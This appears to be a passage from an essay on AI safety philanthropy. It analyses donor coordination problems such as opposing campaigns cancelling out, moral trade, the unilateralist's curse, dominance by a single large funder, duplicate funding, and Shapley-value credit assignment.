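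Bracketing can give contradictory verdicts when effects on different people are linked. Suppose a grant changes the welfare of three groups by b, 1 − b and b − 2, where b could be anything from −10 to +10. The first two groups together are certain to gain 1 and the last two together to lose 1, but the donor can't tell whether the total for all three is positive or negative. The grant therefore counts as good if the donor brackets the third group, but bad if the donor brackets the first.

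Setting aside the far future also does little to settle the dispute between the three strategic theories. A takeover by AI would kill or disempower people alive today, so the disagreement about whether research makes a takeover more likely remains. A donor who couldn't resolve it would have to bracket much of what AI safety grants are meant to achieve, and would probably give to global health or animal welfare instead.

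Many people reject the premise that no single credence is defensible. They often argue that everyone has to act, and that a careful best guess, however rough, should do at least slightly better than a coin toss. Forecasters beat chance on questions about the next few years, but nobody has a record of forecasting the effects of grants over centuries. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose doesn't give anyone a reason to believe that the option they choose is better. Others reply that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad and so cancel out, but this treats complex cluelessness as simple cluelessness.

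A more modest reply seems stronger to donors who mainly worry about a catastrophe within ten or twenty years. A grant's effect on that risk depends on a much shorter chain of causes than its effect on the far future. The chain runs through things people can investigate, such as whether companies delay releases over visible faults and whether legislators change their votes after a briefing. These questions are hard, but evidence can narrow the range of answers. Greaves's problem would return in full if donors asked whether humanity's survival is good for the universe over the next million years. Donors who find that question unanswerable can still want the people alive now to survive.

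## Donors whose spending works against one another

A donor can decide how to divide their own budget but not how other donors spend theirs. Each donor may act sensibly by their own theory and still help produce a result that none of them would have chosen.

### Campaigns that cancel

Donors on opposite sides of the Great American AI Act could cancel out each other's campaigns. In a simple model of such a contest, the first side's chance of winning is

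x/(x + y),

where x and y are what the two sides spend. At $10 million each, the chance is one half. At $20 million each, it is still one half, so the added $20 million bought nothing.

This can happen even when both donors act sensibly. If one side adds $10 million and the other doesn't respond, the first side's chance rises from 50% to 67%. If the other side has already added its $10 million, matching it raises the first side's chance from 33% to 50%. Adding the money gains about 17 points in either case.

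Each side stops adding money when another dollar would do more good elsewhere. Suppose winning is worth W to each side, measured in dollars given to its next-best grants, and the two sides spend x and y. One more dollar from the first side adds Wy/(x + y)² to its expected gain. When the two sides spend equally, that added gain falls to one dollar at x = W/4. Donors who think winning is worth $40 million will therefore spend $10 million each. If both sides come to think it is worth $80 million, they will spend $20 million each and their odds of winning will stay the same. So as AI comes to seem more dangerous, opposed safety donors may waste more money offsetting each other's spending.

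The model accounts only for money. In Alex Bores's primary, for example, the side with almost twice the money lost, though the model would have given it only a 65% chance of winning.

### Trading instead of fighting

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines two colleagues who each plan to give $1,000, Rebecca to a group fighting a gun-control bill and Christopher to a group supporting it. An onlooker points out that their gifts will cancel out, so they agree to send all $2,000 to Oxfam, a poverty charity they both like. Each would still prefer that only their own side get $1,000, but the other would not have allowed that.

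The deal can work even if each thinks their own side spends money better. Let r be the effect of a dollar on the other side, as a fraction of the effect of a dollar on one's own, and let v be the value of a dollar to the shared charity on the same scale. Fighting with D dollars each is worth D(1 − r), and trading is worth 2Dv, so a donor should trade if

v > (1 − r)/2.

Suppose two donors on opposite sides of a campaign could agree to each give a dollar to Oxfam instead. A donor who thinks their own campaigners are twice as effective as the opposition should accept if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as an unopposed dollar to the campaign.

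Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in moral views, whereas supporters of the three strategic theories disagree mostly about facts. He doesn't think the distinction matters much, since people also trade shares when they disagree about what the shares will be worth. AI donors could redirect their money to methods for verifying agreements between companies or states, which would be useful under all three theories. They could also keep arguing about the facts, since changing one donor's mind would be worth more than any swap.

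Such deals are rare, largely because of trust. Ord separates trust about facts from trust about counterfactuals. Donors can handle the first by showing each other receipts, or by placing money with a third party and forfeiting it if they cheat. It is much harder for Christopher to know whether Rebecca would have given the $1,000 to the gun group without the deal. She may not know herself, and no contract can settle it. A donor could also plan a hostile campaign in the hope that someone would pay to stop it. Ord thinks people would stop making offers in any area where this did more harm than good.

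Unequal spending makes a fair deal harder to find. Ord suggests that a $10,000 donor and a $1,000 donor could cancel $1,000 each and leave $9,000 for the first donor's charity. That seems fair if both gifts are tiny parts of evenly matched campaigns. But suppose donor A spends $10 million supporting a bill, donor B spends $10 million opposing it, and a company that won't join the deal spends $5 million supporting it. In the contest model, the bill has a 15/25 or 60% chance of passing. If A and B both withdraw, only the company is still spending, and the chance rises to 100%. To keep it at 60%, B would have to keep spending about $3.3 million. Ord proposes a market where donors name their own exchange rates, such as cancelling each dollar against 80 cents from the other side. This could handle the imbalance if donors knew what everyone else would spend, which they often don't when money is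 anonymous.

Campaign finance law is another obstacle. Before the 2012 US election, a website called Repledge offered to match donations to the two main parties against each other and send the matched money to charity. Its founder asked the Federal Election Commission for advice, and the commissioners split 3–3. The site went offline before anyone could trade. Ord knew of nothing that would prevent a similar market for donations that aren't election contributions, so a deal about lobbying for or against a bill may be easier than one about super PACs.

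### When the most optimistic donor decides

A campaign that someone opposes may come to nothing. Other projects need only one willing donor, and nobody can pay to undo them afterwards. As with the ten funders who might each overrate a harmful project, the risk grows with the number who could pay for it alone. If N donors each independently have a probability p of making that mistake, the chance that at least one of them funds it is

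1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With five donors who each have a 10% chance of making the mistake, that is about 41%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the *unilateralist's curse*. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. It can happen even if no donor is selfish or biased and their average estimate is right, because the highest estimate determines what happens. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who thought a few could do little harm, imported some, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

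Requiring every donor to agree creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic donor then decides and good projects go unfunded. The next table keeps the 10% chance that a donor wrongly approves a harmful project and adds an invented 30% chance that a donor wrongly rejects a good one.

| Who must approve | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project gets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The only donor | 10% | 30% |
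| Any one of three | 27% | 3% |
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.2% |
| Three of five | 1% | 16% |
| All five | 0.001% | 83% |

A majority vote looks very good here only because the donors' mistakes are independent. If all five make the same mistake because they share a wrong theory, the chance of funding the harmful project is 10% under every rule. If they hold different theories, a majority could block every halt campaign simply because few large donors believe in a halt.

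Bostrom and colleagues suggest that donors share their evidence before deciding. If that isn't possible, each donor can ask what the project is probably worth given that everyone else has declined it, and require a higher estimate before funding it. In one of their calculations, a project's true value and each person's error both typically vary by about one unit. A person acting alone should go ahead whenever their estimate is above zero. If two people could act, each should require an estimate of 0.54, and if four could, each should require 1. Donors can also hold a vote, or imagine one, and follow the likely result. They can still think the majority is wrong, as long as they don't act on that belief.

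Funders find it hard to share what they know. A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund has described rejecting applications because of plausible reports of faked data, or because nobody could tell the proposed work from ordinary research on making models more capable. Other donors later paid for many of the projects the fund had turned down. Some didn't know the fund had already said no; they assumed it would approve the project and only wanted to move faster. The fund often couldn't publish its reasons without breaking a confidence or hurting the applicant. In one case, though, another funder paid while the grantmaker was still looking into some mild worries, and as far as the grantmaker could tell, none of them came true.

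Some donors reply that the unilateralist's curse doesn't apply to giving, because a project can receive any amount between nothing and its full budget. They are partly right, since an optimist who can pay only a fifth of the cost can't decide alone whether the project goes ahead. The curse is strongest where a modest grant is enough to start something irreversible, such as a new AI company or the publication of a dangerous method.

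### Whether deference suppresses good projects

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people already have too many reasons to conform. Dissenters lose funding and promotions and, in some times and places, their freedom. Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman did great good by acting against the views of those around them. A general rule of deferring to others would have made such actions rarer. The essay recommends debating the specific harm a project might do instead.

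Bostrom and colleagues raise much the same objection themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers. They answer that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. They also think the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting excessive conformity. In that case, it would still be a real effect, and people should correct for it wherever conformity is weak.

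*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) describes a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. Such safeguards are weakest for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and Armstrong puts future AI in all three categories. A grant to found an AI company resembles passing on the malaria drug without later trials to test it.

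The balance also depends on how much harm the worst projects do. A reader connected with the crowdfunding site Manifund compared funders with early investors in startups, who can afford 99 failures if they find one huge success. Suppose that among 100 projects, one does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do nothing. Funding them all gains 600 units. If instead two do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding them all loses 1,000. The reader thought the first case more realistic. Someone who thinks early safety money helped start the race to build dangerous AI would find the second more realistic.

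A commenter on the essay suggested a good compromise: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Donors would develop their own theories and defend them openly, then consult people with other theories before doing anything irreversible. They wouldn't need anyone else's permission to fund an unpopular research project that can do little damage.

### One very large funder

A field with a single large funder mostly avoids the unilateralist's curse, but that funder's preferences affect what everyone else tries to do. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, compares the position to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. A plan dropped for that reason would not appear in any record of rejected applications.

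The clearest case is Good Ventures' 2024 decision to stop funding a few small areas, which together received less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking, and by default not to enter new ones. Its announcement named research on digital minds but didn't list every area it was leaving. People considering a new organisation therefore had to guess which subjects Good Ventures would no longer fund, and a cautious founder would probably avoid related subjects too.

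Moskovitz said money was no longer the scarcest thing he contributed. Each unusual grant also used up his attention, energy and political influence, and outsiders held him responsible for whatever grantees did later. He wrote that people in San Francisco still blamed him for supporting a district attorney he hadn't voted for, because a group that had received a grant for other work later backed that candidate. He didn't want to keep finding out that he had paid to give a platform to somebody he loathed. He said he would welcome other donors, and that he seemed powerful because they were absent.

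Habryka replied that the exclusions affected the kind of strange, open-ended work that had drawn donors such as Tallinn and Buterin to the field. He thought smart people would be less likely to join a field that avoided odd questions. Moskovitz's defenders could point out that nearly everyone gives less to these causes than he does. A donor who wants to be responsible for fewer things isn't forbidding others to fund them.

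The argument is harder to settle when no other donor funds the work. Good Ventures also thought it was the wrong funder for some AI policy groups on the political right. An Open Philanthropy staff member said this mattered little because other donors had millions of dollars available for such groups but too few good proposals to fund. But people who expect a rejection don't write proposals, so the exclusion could have partly caused the shortage. Habryka also thought the staff didn't know most of the people who could do the work. By October 2025, Good Ventures was willing to consider a wider range of these grants. If many good applicants have appeared since then, that would support Habryka's explanation.

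Coefficient's advice to outside donors suggests that the gaps in funding are large and that a small donor can do unusually well by supporting work the largest one won't. Lewars quotes Coefficient's claim that it can typically recommend opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants in AI safety.

Lewars would like several more funders of Coefficient's size. He accepts that this brings back the unilateralist's curse, but he expects fewer than fifteen such funders and thinks they could consult one another. By the table's figures, if fifteen funders decided separately, there would be a 79% chance that at least one would pay for the harmful project, so his answer depends almost entirely on their consulting one another. He also argues that a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake, which seems right. He runs an advisory firm for donors and a small fund,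 and tells readers to discount his view for that reason.

### When a field only looks covered

A critic of Coefficient's technical grants makes the more serious charge that the funder pays for very little of the theoretical work its strategy requires. As the critic understands it, Coefficient hopes that AI systems of roughly human ability, aligned well enough to be useful, will help solve the problem of aligning much stronger ones. Someone would first have to state that problem precisely, which takes theoretical work in philosophy and mathematics, or nobody could tell whether the answer was safe.

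If that were all, the portfolio would merely be incomplete. But the critic thinks that because Coefficient is so large, its grants give others the impression that technical research is covered. Other donors then look elsewhere, and researchers who would prefer to work on theory take jobs in experimental work because that is where the jobs are. Let G be the good the grants do directly and L the value of the theoretical work that would have existed if the field had not looked covered. The portfolio is worth

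G − L,

and is net negative if L is larger. The critic thinks the omission serious enough that it plausibly changes the sign. It would be worse still if the experimental work helped companies build strong systems before anyone had stated the problem.

The sign can change in this way even if every grant is good, which is a problem for a funder that checks its grants one at a time. But the critic offers little evidence on the size of L beyond having met two people who more or less burned out after taking work they thought wouldn't matter. Theory may also be scarce because few people can do it well or because funders can't judge it. One could ask donors who decided against funding theoretical work whether they thought someone else was already paying for it.

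### Paying twice for the same project

Donors who agree about a project can also work against each other. If two of them each cover its full cost, the second gift may do harm, because it can make a small organisation grow too fast. Donors need to communicate to avoid this.

Around the start of 2023, a project was discussing a grant with Open Philanthropy when it received $200,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy then agreed to pay for the lower of the project's two budgets, minus $200,000. In an early public account, someone accused Open Philanthropy of breaking a promise, but they had the order of events wrong and apologised. The project's representative still thought the outcome was unfair. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had in effect given Open Philanthropy $200,000 more to spend on its own priorities.

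A large funder can offer to pay the whole cost of a project and reduce its share if another donor joins, which is quicker than making the grantee wait for everybody to decide. One researcher whose grant had shrunk this way found it perfectly reasonable. But if the reduction is always dollar for dollar, other donors learn to avoid anything the large funder might support, and grantees have a reason to hide other offers.

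Habryka described a compromise he used when advising funds of similar size. If one funder wants a group to have $400,000 in total and another wants it to have $600,000, each pays half of its preferred figure. The group gets $500,000, and neither funder gains by waiting for the other to go first. This works best when both funders are honest about what they would have paid alone, so Ord's problem of counterfactual trust applies here too.

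### Sharing the credit

Two donors may each have been necessary to a project's success, but they can't both take credit for its full value. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, objects to the usual measure of impact, which credits each donor with the whole difference their gift made, because those credits may not add up to what the donors achieved together.

He prefers the *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. It imagines the donors arriving one at a time, credits each with what their arrival adds, and averages over every possible order. For two donors, A's credit is

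½ [V(A) + V(A and B) − V(B)].

The donors to the training programme and the research lab could claim 4 and 5 units for a pair worth only 6. Alone, the programme is worth 1 unit and the lab 2. If the programme's donor comes first, the programme adds 1 and the lab adds 5. If the lab's donor comes first, the lab adds 2 and the programme adds 4. Averaging over the two orders gives 2.5 for the programme and 3.5 for the lab, which add up to 6.

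*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* argues that a donor who pays $5,000 and claims to have saved a life takes too much credit, because the claim leaves out everyone else whose work made the gift effective. Shapley values, which divide credit among all contributors, are therefore a good way to judge a donor's record, but they can mislead a donor who is choosing the next grant. In an example from *I think in this case counterfactuals are more useful than Shapley values*, a donor with $5,000 can fund a project that saves three lives but is 99.9% certain to get the money from someone else, or one that saves one life and has no other donor. A simple Shapley calculation gives the donor credit for 1.5 lives for the first project and 1 for the second, yet funding the first saves only about 0.003 extra lives on average. A donor who already knows what others will do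 should treat their choices as fixed and ask what the next dollar changes.

Sharing credit among donors also requires agreement on the combined value of what they funded. A supporter of the developer-led theory might value a training programme and the company that hires its graduates at +6 together, while a supporter of a halt values them at −6. Both can calculate each donor's share, but they will disagree about whether it is credit or blame.

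The Shapley value divides blame in the same way. Suppose a project does 10 units of harm and either of two donors would have paid for it alone. Each can correctly say that refusing would have changed nothing, so by the usual measure neither did any harm. The Shapley value assigns 5 units of harm to each. Moskovitz defended the 2017 grant by saying that OpenAI would have existed without it. By this reasoning, his defence is a good answer to the question of what the grant changed, but a weaker answer to the question of which donors share responsibility for what OpenAI became. The same applies to credit for any safety work there that the donors would like to claim.
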